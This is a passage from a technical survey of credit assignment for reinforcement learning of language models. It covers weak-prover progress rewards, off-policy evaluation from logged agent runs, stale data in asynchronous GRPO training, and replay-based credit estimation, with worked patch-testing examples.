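| Learner's chance before and after the step | Progress, $K=1$ | Progress, $K=4$ | Progress, $K=32$ |
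|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.201 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 |

For small changes, progress is largest when $K$ is roughly $1/q$. Using a single $K$ for all problems therefore emphasizes some and nearly ignores the rest. The best $K$ also falls as the learner improves.

A best-of-$K$ prover never reverses the learner's ranking of two steps, because $1-(1-q)^K$ always rises with $q$. It widens the differences between steps on hard problems and narrows them on easy ones. Keeping the ranking makes this prover a safe choice, but it also means the prover can't correct a learner whose ranking hurts its long-term improvement, such as the one that stops testing its patches before it has learned to repair them. A prover with different skills could correct that learner, but might also mislead it.

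### Telling steps apart without misranking them

Setlur and colleagues state two conditions for a good prover. Its advantages must differ clearly between the steps that the learner takes, and it must not rank those steps too differently from the learner. They call a prover that meets both conditions complementary. Their theorem says that one small update raises the learner's value by at least a constant times

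$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a}\, A^{\mu}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{a}\, A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the learner and the steps $a$ are ones it would take. The first term measures how well the prover tells the steps apart. The second is positive when prover and learner tend to agree and negative when they tend to disagree.

The proof loses a minus sign partway through, so the bound doesn't follow as stated. A direct calculation for the same kind of update, with a small learning rate, shows that the learner's immediate gain is proportional to

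$$\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[A^{\pi}(s,a)^2 + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\Big].$$

Both conditions still apply in this version, but they multiply instead of adding. Suppose the learner takes each of two steps half the time and succeeds 2% of the time after the first and never after the second. Its own advantages are $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, and without a prover the expression is 0.0001. A prover that succeeds 60% of the time after the first step and 20% after the second has advantages of $+0.2$ and $-0.2$. With $\alpha = 1$, the expression becomes 0.0021, so the learner improves 21 times as fast. If the prover's two success rates are swapped, the expression is $-0.0019$ and the learner gets worse.

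If the learner never succeeds after either step, the expression is 0, no matter how sharply the prover distinguishes them. The prover still moves the learner toward the first step, but this helps only if the learner later discovers how to finish from there.

Under either version of the formula, a weak prover can help a stronger learner as long as it distinguishes well between the learner's steps and its ranking of them mostly matches the learner's.

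Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task. The learner writes ten symbols and gets a reward only if they contain a hidden sequence, such as 3, 6, 0, 3, 5. The prover knows the sequence, and its strength is a number that sets how heavily it favors the next correct symbol. The learner initially performed about as well as a prover of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached perfect accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations, while training on the outcome alone took more than 10,000. Only provers of strength between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers seldom completed the sequence even when the learner had part of it right, and stronger ones completed it about equally often whatever the learner had already written.

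This test used nearly exact values, so it shows what a prover can do without verifier errors. Agreement is also easy here, because a prover that favors the next correct symbol will rarely prefer a wrong one.

### Searching with Gemma models

The next tests used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which Setlur and colleagues had fine-tuned on MATH and did not train further during the tests. A beam search sampled three next steps from each partial solution and kept those with the highest sum of Q-value and weighted progress, where progress was measured under a best-of-4 prover. For comparison, the model wrote many complete solutions and a scorer trained on outcomes picked one.

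The search was about 10 percentage points more accurate for the two smaller models and 8 points for the largest. It also needed less compute to match the accuracy of choosing among 128 complete solutions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction: a factor of 1.5 to 5 in the abstract and 5 to 10 in the section on these experiments. A beam search using only the Q-values needed about eight times as much compute as the search with progress.

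The last comparison is the most telling because the best-of-4 prover added no new information. Setlur and colleagues didn't run the prover, but computed its values by applying the formula to their predictions of the model's own Q-values. The improvement over Q-values alone must therefore come from counting progress as well as position, and from the way the formula stretches differences between Q-values.

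For the 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-$K$ prover gave better results with $K = 4$ than with $K = 2$, 8, 16 or 32 at every beam size. Setlur and colleagues also tried using one Gemma model to measure progress for another. The 9-billion prover was best for the 2-billion model, and the 27-billion prover was best for the 9-billion model. For the 27-billion model, the 9-billion prover was better than the 27-billion one, as we would expect if the largest model could recover from most of its own steps.

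### Training with a weak prover

Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, starting from versions already trained on their own correct solutions. They weighted progress by 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. According to the main text, accuracy rose by 11 and 15 points, respectively, over 7 points more than with outcome rewards alone, though an appendix gives the advantage for the 9-billion model as 6 points. The models also reached the accuracy of outcome training in about a sixth and a fifth of the iterations, respectively. Three runs of each model with different random seeds ended within 0.3 points of each other, at about 26% accuracy for the smaller model and 56% for the larger.

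The 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models, as they were before reinforcement learning, served as two fixed provers. The 2-billion prover worked better for both learners. The learner surpassed each prover within a few updates, yet the verifier trained on that prover continued to help.

Setlur and colleagues tested whether a strong prover fails only because it gets no credit for finishing sooner. With that credit, a useful step would register as progress because it leaves less work to do. For the 2-billion-parameter learner, they discounted the 9-billion prover's reward for every step it still needed, but this prover still gave worse results than the undiscounted 2-billion one. They attribute this to a strong prover's tendency to ignore the learner's partial solution and solve the problem in its own way, which takes about as long from any starting point.

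Progress rewards also seem to have helped the learner find solutions it had missed before. Of the problems that the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model failed to solve in 256 attempts, the learner trained with progress rewards solved many more than the learner trained on outcomes. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the learner trained on outcomes did worse than the fine-tuned model, probably because its attempts had become too similar.

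The sixfold saving counts only the reinforcement learning iterations, not the work of training the verifiers. For each model, the verifiers' training data included over 300,000 partial solutions with 20 completions each, or about 6 million completions. By comparison, the 2-billion-parameter learner generated about 320,000 solutions in its entire training run (10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32). The completions are shorter than full solutions, and a fixed prover's verifier can be reused for several learners, but for a single learner, training the verifier may well take more computation than it saves.

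### Keeping the prover up to date

Setlur and colleagues expected that updating the prover during training would increase the benefit, but they couldn't do so, and they list the choice of prover for a changing learner as an open problem. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a simple way to make the prover improve along with the learner. Their method already estimates the learner's chance of success at several points in a solution by having the learner complete it from each point. Applying the best-of-$N$ formula to these estimates gives the prover's values, so there is no verifier to train or for the learner to exploit.

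They suggest setting $N$ to the number of completions, which would make the signal very noisy. With nine completions, the prover's value is 0 if none succeed and $1 - (8/9)^9 \approx 0.65$ if one does, so a single lucky completion could count as a lot of progress.

Guo and colleagues' experiments use the learner's own advantages, so the prover is the learner. In theory this changes only the noise, but less noise can matter a great deal. On GSM8K, a model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 56.7% with their method, compared with 45.7% with GRPO. Much of the gap came from a separate change, training only on tokens the model had been unsure about, because GRPO reached 53.6% with the same change.

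In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation such estimates require. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four completions from each cut and rewarded each segment for the change in the learner's success rate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, this beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but the completions made up 91% of all the tokens generated. With equal numbers of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates while the other method made 50, and GRPO finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Using one completion per cut instead of four reduced GRPO's lead to 6.8 points with equal tokens and 2.2 points with equal training time.

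Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that their method outperformed GRPO after equal training time, so the result evidently depends on the model, the problems and the implementation. Singh and colleagues trained only small models, with at most a few hundred tokens per solution. Their figures also don't apply directly to a frozen verifier, because the completions for its training data are generated only once.

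In a separate experiment, they gave the step reward a very large weight and scored 12.4 points below GRPO, even at equal numbers of updates. Throughout this decline, the part of the update that only a step reward can contribute almost exactly matched an independent estimate of the direction of improvement. A step reward can therefore point in the right direction at every update and still damage the policy when its weight is too large.

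### When the learner never succeeds

A prover should be most useful when the learner's own success rate is too low to learn from. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests the extreme case with a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved before training, finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. A best-of-4 prover made from the same model never solved it either, so every step's progress was 0 and training changed nothing.

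They then trained two better models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the tasks, and used the best of four attempts by each as a prover. About half of the learner's steps now had nonzero progress under the first prover, and about 60% did under the second. The learner still solved no tasks, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. On a small version of the task with three branches of three nodes, where the learner began at about 20%, progress rewards worked, as did all the other methods they tried.

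Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers ranked steps too differently from the learner. The provers may also have been too strong. If four attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 98.5% of the time for the first model and 99.9% for the second, which leaves little room for progress. A third reason may be that, under the corrected formula, a learner that never succeeds has advantages of exactly 0, so even an ideal prover can bring it no immediate gain.

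(The implementation was their own, because Setlur and colleagues had released no code. It used fresh completions instead of a trained verifier.)

Changing the tasks did work. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in graphs with five branches of five nodes and trained on outcomes alone, and the model learned to solve the large graphs as well. Much easier graphs, with only two branches or only two nodes per branch, didn't help by themselves. A mixture of all the sizes did, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty.

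### Progress from a verification step

None of these experiments focused on verification steps, so what follows is inference. In the patch-testing example, the first condition requires the test to change the prover's chance of success. This condition fails for a prover that can't repair anything and for one that repairs every fault with or without the test. For either prover, the test's contrast consists only of the 0.05 penalty for running it.

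The second condition requires the prover to rank testing and skipping as the learner does, or at least not to strongly prefer the opposite order. When a fault can surface later, the contrast for testing is $+0.07$ under the learner and $-0.05$ under an optimal prover, so the training signal's contrast is $0.07 - 0.05\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, training favors the test. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight that Setlur and colleagues used for their smaller learner, training discourages a test that the learner still needs. The same prover could help the unskilled learner that has no second chance after skipping, because that learner's contrast becomes $-0.02 + 0.25\alpha$, which is positive at either weight.

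How the designers compute a best-of-$K$ prover also affects the value of checks. Ignoring the penalty for testing, the learner that repairs half the faults its tests reveal and catches none otherwise succeeds 70% of the time if it skips the test and 85% if it runs it. If a best-of-4 prover continues from the same patch, skipping is still worth 0.70, because all four attempts fail when the patch is faulty and the prover submits it untested. Testing is worth 0.98, because after a failed test at least one of four repairs succeeds 94% of the time.

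The shortcut formula gives a different result if the verifier can't detect the fault. The verifier predicts 0.70 for skipping, and the formula turns this into $1 - 0.3^4 \approx 0.99$, as if every attempt began with a fresh patch. Testing is still worth 0.98, so a very useful test now looks slightly harmful. In mathematics, the mistake is in the text, so a good verifier may detect it. Agents' faults are often hidden until something reveals them, so running the $K$ attempts from the actual state would be safer.

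Designers can also measure progress without a prover. *ProCredit* (2026) describes a method for agents that reruns a task's acceptance checks partway through and measures the share that pass. An agent can raise this share only by changing the state of its environment, so it can't earn the reward by making its own predictions look better. But if the agent runs a test that only reads the program, the share stays the same, so the test would get no credit and the repair it made possible would get all of it. The method's gains were smaller for larger models, which have fewer failed attempts to learn from.

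## Logged agent runs: estimating values without new trials

Most of the methods so far score a step by running a policy from that step to the end of the task. With agents this can take hours, and it may be impossible if the task used a live website that has since changed. But developers usually have logs of earlier runs. Suppose the logs come from a coding agent that tested its patches 10% of the time, and its developers want to know how well an agent that tests 90% of the time would do.

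Estimating values from logged runs is a problem of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy collected. The logging policy, $\pi_0$, produced the log, and the target policy, $\pi$, is the one whose value the developers want. Off-policy evaluation corrects for the data having come from a different policy, but the developers still have to choose the target. It could be a weak reference, the current learner or an optimal agent, and even perfectly accurate estimates for the three could lead to different conclusions about whether testing is worthwhile.

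### Reweighting the log

The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the runs that the target policy would produce more often. The probability of a run $\tau$ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The environment responds in the same way to either policy, so its part cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_0}(\tau)} = \prod_t \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

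Multiplying each run's reward by this weight gives the right average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w R] = \sum_\tau P_{\pi_0}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_0}(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_{\pi}(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R].$$

In the patch example, the learner earns 0.80 on average when it tests and 0.70 when it doesn't. A logged test gets a weight of $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and a logged skip gets $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. The weighted average is $0.1 \times 9 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.70 = 0.79$, which is what an agent that tests 90% of the time would earn.

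If each run contains three such decisions, the weights multiply, so a run with three tests gets a weight of 729. About one logged run in a thousand has three tests, but 73% of the target policy's runs would. A log of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing none. If every run earns a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, the estimate will be about 0.27 when the log has no run with three tests, 1.0 when it has one and 1.73 when it has two.

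The effective sample size, roughly the number of runs divided by the average squared weight, measures this loss of precision. For one decision, the average squared weight is $0.1 \times 81 + 0.9/81 \approx 8.1$, so the effective sample size is about 12% of the number of runs. For three decisions, the average squared weight is $8.1^3$, or over 500, and the effective sample size falls to about 0.2% of the number of runs.

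Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If no ratio exceeds $C$ and a run has $H$ decisions, the number of runs their guarantee requires grows like $C^H$. Small differences between policies also compound over a long run. If an agent takes 64 turns, a ratio of 1.1 at every turn produces a weight of about 450.

A common improvement is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This method, called weighted importance sampling, gives exactly 1 in all three cases above. It is biased in small samples but consistent, meaning its estimate approaches the right value as the log grows.

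### When the log can't identify the value

If the logging agent never tested, its log would contain only untested patches, 70% of them correct. The log would be the same whether the agent repairs one fault in ten after a failed test or all of them, so the contrast for testing could be $-0.02$ or $+0.25$. Reweighting doesn't help, because the weight for a test would be $0.9/0$ and the log has no tested run to apply it to.

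Plain importance sampling still produces an estimate of 0.07, because it gives each skip a weight of 0.1. Weighted importance sampling gives 0.70, which looks plausible but is the value of never testing. For a better estimate, developers need something from outside the log, such as a simulator, or an assumption that the agent repairs faults on this task as often as on other tasks where it did test.

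Even a log with plenty of tests can mislead if the agent's choices depended on something the log leaves out. In an extreme example adapted from Zhang, a hidden coin flip decides whether the agent tests, and every run succeeds. Testing may always work, while skipping would have failed in exactly the runs where the agent tested. In that case, testing raises the success rate by 50 points. But the log would be identical if skipping always worked and testing would have failed in exactly the runs where the agent skipped, which would mean that testing lowers the success rate by 50 points. Developers can avoid this problem with a language model by logging everything it read and the probabilities it sampled from, since nothing else influences its choice except chance.

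### Per-decision weights

We estimate an action's Q-value from only the logged runs that contain it. We apply ratios to the decisions after the action but not to the action itself, because a Q-value assumes that the agent takes it. If the two policies behave identically after the test, the plain averages of 0.80 and 0.70 are correct estimates of the target policy's Q-values.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, also drop the ratios of decisions that come after a reward. Let $M$ be the number of logged runs in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, let $r_{m,k}$ be the $k$-th reward after that action in run $m$, and let $\rho_{m,i}$ be the ratio for the $i$-th later decision. Without discounting, their per-decision estimate is

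$$\hat{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{T_m} r_{m,k} \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \rho_{m,i},$$

where $T_m$ is the number of rewards from that action to the end of the run. A later decision can't change a reward that has already arrived, and its ratio averages 1, so leaving it out adds no bias. Precup and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased and consistent if the logging policy gives every action some probability in every state.

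How much this helps depends on when the rewards arrive. If the penalty for a test counts as soon as the agent runs it, the ratios of later tests no longer multiply that penalty. But many language-model agents get a single reward at the end of the run, which must still be multiplied by all the ratios.

### Predicting values from single steps

Fitted Q evaluation, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced, doesn't weight runs at all. It splits the log into single steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. It starts from an arbitrary guess $\hat{Q}_0$ and repeatedly fits a new function to targets computed from the previous one:

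$$\hat{Q}_{k} = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big[ f(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat{Q}_{k-1}(s',a') \Big]^2.$$

Here $F$ is the set of functions the model can represent. The target policy appears only in the sum over $a'$. Replacing that sum with the highest Q-value over $a'$, as Q-learning does, would estimate the optimal policy's Q-values from the same log.

This method can combine steps from different runs. In the example with three decisions, a log of 1,000 runs has about one run with three tests, but it has about 300 tests in total. All of them are useful if the state records everything that matters about the past. For a language-model agent, that state is usually the whole text so far, which two runs rarely share, so the estimate depends on how well the fitted function generalizes from similar situations.

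Fitted Q evaluation is generally biased with limited data. For consistency, the log must cover the states and actions that the target policy would reach, and $F$ must satisfy a demanding condition called completeness, which means that the expected targets computed from any function in $F$ are also in $F$. It isn't enough for $F$ to contain the true Q-function. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) cites a proof that, without completeness, the number of samples needed can grow with the number of states, even if the log has the required coverage and $F$ contains the true Q-function.

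The errors can be severe. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used fitted Q evaluation to score 20 policies on each of 32 tasks. The correlation between the estimates and the policies' actual returns averaged 0.01. A penalty on overestimated values raised it to 0.37, which is still too low to choose reliably between policies.

### Combining predictions with weights

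Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start with predicted Q-values and use importance weights to correct them. Working backward from the end of a run, they compute

$$\hat{V}_t^{\text{DR}} = \hat{V}(s_t) + \rho_t \left[ r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1}^{\text{DR}} - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) \right], \qquad \hat{V}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat{Q}(s,a).$$

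The bracket is the prediction's error on the logged step, so the ratio multiplies only what the prediction missed. The estimate is unbiased, however poor the predictions are, if three conditions hold: the ratios are correct, the logging policy sometimes takes every action the target policy might take, and $\hat{Q}$ comes from separate data. With $\hat{Q} = 0$, this reduces to per-decision importance sampling. (The name "doubly robust" comes from the case where the ratios must also be estimated. If either the ratios or the predictions are right, the estimate is then unbiased in the limit of a large log.)

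The patch example gives an idea of the benefit. With one decision and 1,000 runs, the standard errors are approximately:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Running the target policy itself | 0.012 |
| Plain importance sampling | 0.075 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.032 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust, with exact $\hat{Q}$ | 0.032 |

Testing 90% of the time instead of 10% raises the expected reward by 0.08, a difference that plain importance sampling would barely detect. The last three methods tie because the log has only about 100 tests, and no method can make up for the missing ones. As Jiang and Li point out, even a perfect prediction of the average doesn't remove the randomness in what happens after each action. With longer runs or a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the methods would no longer tie. The replay method for search agents in the next section also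 corrects predicted credit with observed outcomes.

### Truncated weights and whose value they give

Many algorithms cap the weights to keep a few runs from dominating. Capping can change which policy's value the algorithm learns, depending on where the cap is applied.

Retrace, from Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, updates a Q-value using the prediction errors at the steps that follow:

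$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

Retrace multiplies each error by a product of capped ratios, $\min(1, \rho_i)$, for the steps in between, and can also shrink each factor by a constant $\lambda$. When $Q$ is the target policy's true Q-function, each error averages zero whichever action the logging policy took, and multiplying it by a smaller weight doesn't change that, so Retrace still learns the target policy's Q-values. The cap only makes learning slower, since less information from later steps reaches earlier ones.

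V-trace, from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, learns state values instead. A state value averages over the target policy's next action, but the log contains the logging policy's action, so the prediction error itself needs a ratio. If that ratio has a cap $\bar{\rho}$, V-trace learns the value of a different policy:

$$\pi_{\bar{\rho}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\left(\bar{\rho}\,\pi_0(a \mid s),\, \pi(a \mid s)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \min\left(\bar{\rho}\,\pi_0(a' \mid s),\, \pi(a' \mid s)\right)}.$$

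Suppose the logged agent tests 10% of the time and the target agent tests 90% of the time. With importance weights capped at 1, V-trace learns the value of a policy that chooses each action in proportion to the smaller of the two agents' probabilities for it. That smaller probability is 0.1 for both testing and not testing, so V-trace learns the value of an agent that tests half the time.

| Cap $\bar{\rho}$ | How often the evaluated policy tests | Value learned |
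|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 90% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.775 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1/9 or less | 10% | 0.71 |

(V-trace has a second cap, on the ratios that carry errors back to earlier states. Like the cap in Retrace, it affects only the speed of learning. Both results assume that the algorithm can store an exact value for every state.)

### Old runs in asynchronous training

Language-model training raises the same problem whenever the runs come from an older copy of the learner. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, note that a small batch of software tasks can take over 100 minutes to run. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating runs while others update the learner, so the learner has often changed by the time it trains on a run. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a strict limit on the age of the runs leaves machines waiting,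 while a loose one makes the training data more outdated.

PPO, a widely used training method, and its descendant GRPO both compute the ratio $\rho_t$ between the learner's current probability for a token and the probability when an older copy wrote it. For a token with advantage $A$, they maximize

$$\min\left(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right),$$

often with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose the older copy chose to test with probability 10%. Once the learner's probability reaches 12%, successful runs with a test stop pushing it higher. Failed runs without a test keep pushing until the probability of skipping has fallen from 90% to 72%.

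Zheng and colleagues measured how this affects training when the data is old. They trained six models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using each run once. The runs were at most 3 updates old in one condition and 256 to 259 updates old in the other. With the older runs, GRPO's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower for every model, by 2.6 to 10.6 points. For the largest model, the share of clipped tokens rose from 0.05% to 1.22%. A word cloud of frequently clipped tokens included "verify", "determine" and "break". This is weak evidence, but clipping may remove some of the training signal at points where a model starts to check its work.

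Without clipping, training on the same older data at first gave much better results, sometimes as good as with fresh data, but then collapsed. Zheng and colleagues' alternative, M2PO, drops the tokens with the most extreme ratios until the average squared logarithm of the remaining ratios is below 0.04. Using the older data, M2PO came within half a point of GRPO with fresh data for one model and did better for the other five.

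Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested a more extreme schedule. They generated runs in bulk and used them for 1,024 updates, compared with the usual 4. Their method, μ-GRPO, loosens the clipping range to between 0 and 5, but discards any below-average answer containing a token that the learner has made extremely unlikely. Four models appear in both studies, and the table shows the results for two of them:

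| Study | Model | GRPO, fresh or nearly fresh runs | GRPO, old runs | New method, old runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

Tian and colleagues also ran M2PO on their own schedule, and on all five of their models it either beat ordinary GRPO or came within 1.4 points of it, which makes the result more convincing. Both studies report each run's best checkpoint on the test problems, so a late decline wouldn't show up in these figures. Some fresh data still helped μ-GRPO, which, with 4,096 updates in total, reached 48.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it generated new runs four times and 45.7% when it used one batch throughout.

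### What the token ratio leaves uncorrected

To correct an old run fully, the update for token $t$ would need three factors:

$$\underbrace{\prod_{i<t} \rho_i}_{\text{reaching the state}} \times \underbrace{\rho_t}_{\text{choosing the token}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{i>t} \rho_i}_{\text{finishing the run}}.$$

PPO and GRPO use only the middle ratio. Clipping limits how far each token can move the learner, but the reward still comes from a run that the older copy finished, so neither the ratio nor the clipping turns old returns into the current learner's Q-values.

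Suppose the older copy repaired one fault in ten after a failed test, and the current learner repairs half. Training on the old returns would then discourage tests that the learner can now use, as with AgentPRM's frozen labels. The ratios for the repairs would correct this, but the ratio for the decision to test does not. Each successful repair would get a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each failed one $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, which would raise the estimated value of testing from 0.68 to 0.80.

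Tian and colleagues traced why training collapsed with loose clipping to the first factor. When the learner had made a token in a below-average answer extremely unlikely, GRPO kept updating on the tokens after it, which the learner would almost never reach. Ignoring those later tokens prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the unlikely token didn't.

Multiplying all the ratios brings back the problem of huge weights, so recent methods limit the weights. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) replaces the product over earlier tokens with the smallest of their ratios. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) weights whole runs, but scales the weights down when their average within a group exceeds a cap. Training can still be unstable with importance weights. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*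 (2026) compared methods on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, generating new runs every 64 updates. Two methods with importance weights lost much of their accuracy partway through training. A third, which also penalized the learner for drifting too far, kept its gains.

When runs are only slightly old, the missing factors probably matter little. *DORA* (2026) reports that runs from the current model succeeded 58.9% of the time and runs one version old 55.6%, but the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty. The model was improving by only 0.113 points per step, so a three-step lag could account for at most about 0.34 points. Hard problems take longer to answer, so their runs are more likely to be out of date when they finish. If checking also makes runs longer, runs with many checks will tend to be older too.

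However, the average success rate can hide changes in the value of particular steps. In the patch example, the contrast for testing changes sign when the repair rate passes one in six. A learner's repair rate is unlikely to pass that threshold in three updates, but it could in a thousand. The studies of very old data used mathematics problems and programming contests, where the model writes a single answer, so they don't show how often such changes occur in agents that test and repair their work over many turns.

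## Replayed search decisions: a frozen copy of the learner finishes

When logged runs are out of date, the most direct way to get the current learner's Q-values is to go back to a decision and have that learner finish the run from there. This is easy when the state is only text.

### Going back to a partial solution

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, do this for mathematics problems. They feed each partial solution back to the current learner, which finishes it $K$ times (nine by default). The share of correct answers estimates the state value, and a step's advantage is the change in that value:

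$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat{A}(s_t,a_t) = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t).$$

In one of their examples, the learner's success rate is 0.4 before and after the first step, then rises to 1.0 after the second and stays there, so only the second step gets credit. The calculation resembles the soft labels in *Math-Shepherd*, except that the completer is the learner itself, so the labels stay current as it trains.

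Ordinary PPO trains a second network to predict state values. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the network's predictions and the completion-based estimates with reference values from 256 completions. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, while the completion-based estimates usually identified the right one.

On MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B reached 46.0% with VinePPO, 42.8% with PPO and 36.4% with GRPO. For the smaller RhoMath 1.1B, VinePPO reached 23.0% and PPO 18.1%, and even a single completion per state was enough for 19.9%. Each training step took up to twice as long as with PPO for the larger model and five times as long for the smaller one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. (Singh and colleagues' tests, in which GRPO beat a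 similar method at equal numbers of tokens, are a warning that such savings depend on the setup.)

VinePPO uses the extra completions only to measure values, while *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also trains on them. Its method returns to one step of a failed solution, has the learner write several new endings, and compares them with each other. Returning to the step the model itself identified as the first mistake worked better than returning to a random one.

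### Restoring a search agent's tools

An agent with tools has state outside the text. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a search agent whose tool state they can restore. They call their method PCCC-RL, for "prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit".

A typical question is "In which city was the founder of Cedar Museum born?" One passage names the founder and another gives her birthplace. The agent can search for passages, read one in full, verify a claim against text it has seen, or give its final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and the agent cites all the supporting evidence, and 0 otherwise.

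Before each action, the system saves the state of the tools. To measure what an action was worth, it restores that state twice. One branch repeats the action and the other takes an alternative. A frozen copy of the learner then finishes both. All decisions in a batch use the same copy, and a new copy replaces it after the learner trains on that batch.

Let $h$ be the history that the agent has seen, $\mu$ the frozen copy and $g(a' \mid h)$ the probability of drawing $a'$ as the alternative. The credit for action $a$ is

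$$\Delta^{\mu}(h,a) = Q^{\mu}(h,a) - \sum_{a'} g(a' \mid h)\, Q^{\mu}(h,a').$$

This is a contrast averaged over the possible alternatives. The difference $D$ between the two branches' final rewards is an unbiased but very rough estimate of it, since $D$ can only be −1, 0 or 1.

### Correcting many predictions with a few replays

Two extra completions for every decision would be expensive, so PCCC-RL replays only about one decision in seven. A small network trained on earlier batches predicts the credit of every decision, and the replays correct its errors. If $d$ is the prediction, $q$ the probability of replaying the decision, and $S$ equals 1 if the replay happens and 0 if it doesn't, the estimate is

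$$\hat{\Delta} = d + \frac{S}{q}\,(D - d).$$

The estimate is the network's prediction $d$ plus, if the decision was replayed, the observed error $D - d$ divided by $q$. Dividing by $q$ makes up for similar decisions that weren't replayed. Since $S$ averages $q$ and $D$ averages $\Delta^{\mu}$, the estimate averages $d + (\Delta^{\mu} - d) = \Delta^{\mu}$, however poor the prediction is. This holds only if the network's predictions are fixed before the replays and $q$ is the probability the system actually used. The doubly robust estimate for logged runs uses the same idea, but with ratios between policies instead of known replay probabilities.

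Individual estimates can be wild. Suppose the prediction is 0.1 and the decision had a 5% chance of a replay, the lowest that PCCC-RL normally allows. If the replay favors the chosen action, the estimate is $0.1 + 20 \times 0.9 = 18.1$, although no action can be worth more than 1. If the branches tie, it is −1.9. The variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{q} + \left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)(d-\Delta^{\mu})^2,$$

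and better predictions reduce only the second term. Take a decision for which $D$ is 1 in 30% of replays, −1 in 10% and 0 in the rest, so that its credit is 0.2. With $q = 0.1$, the variance is 3.96 if the network predicts 0 and 3.60 if it predicts the credit exactly. Most of the noise comes from the replay itself.

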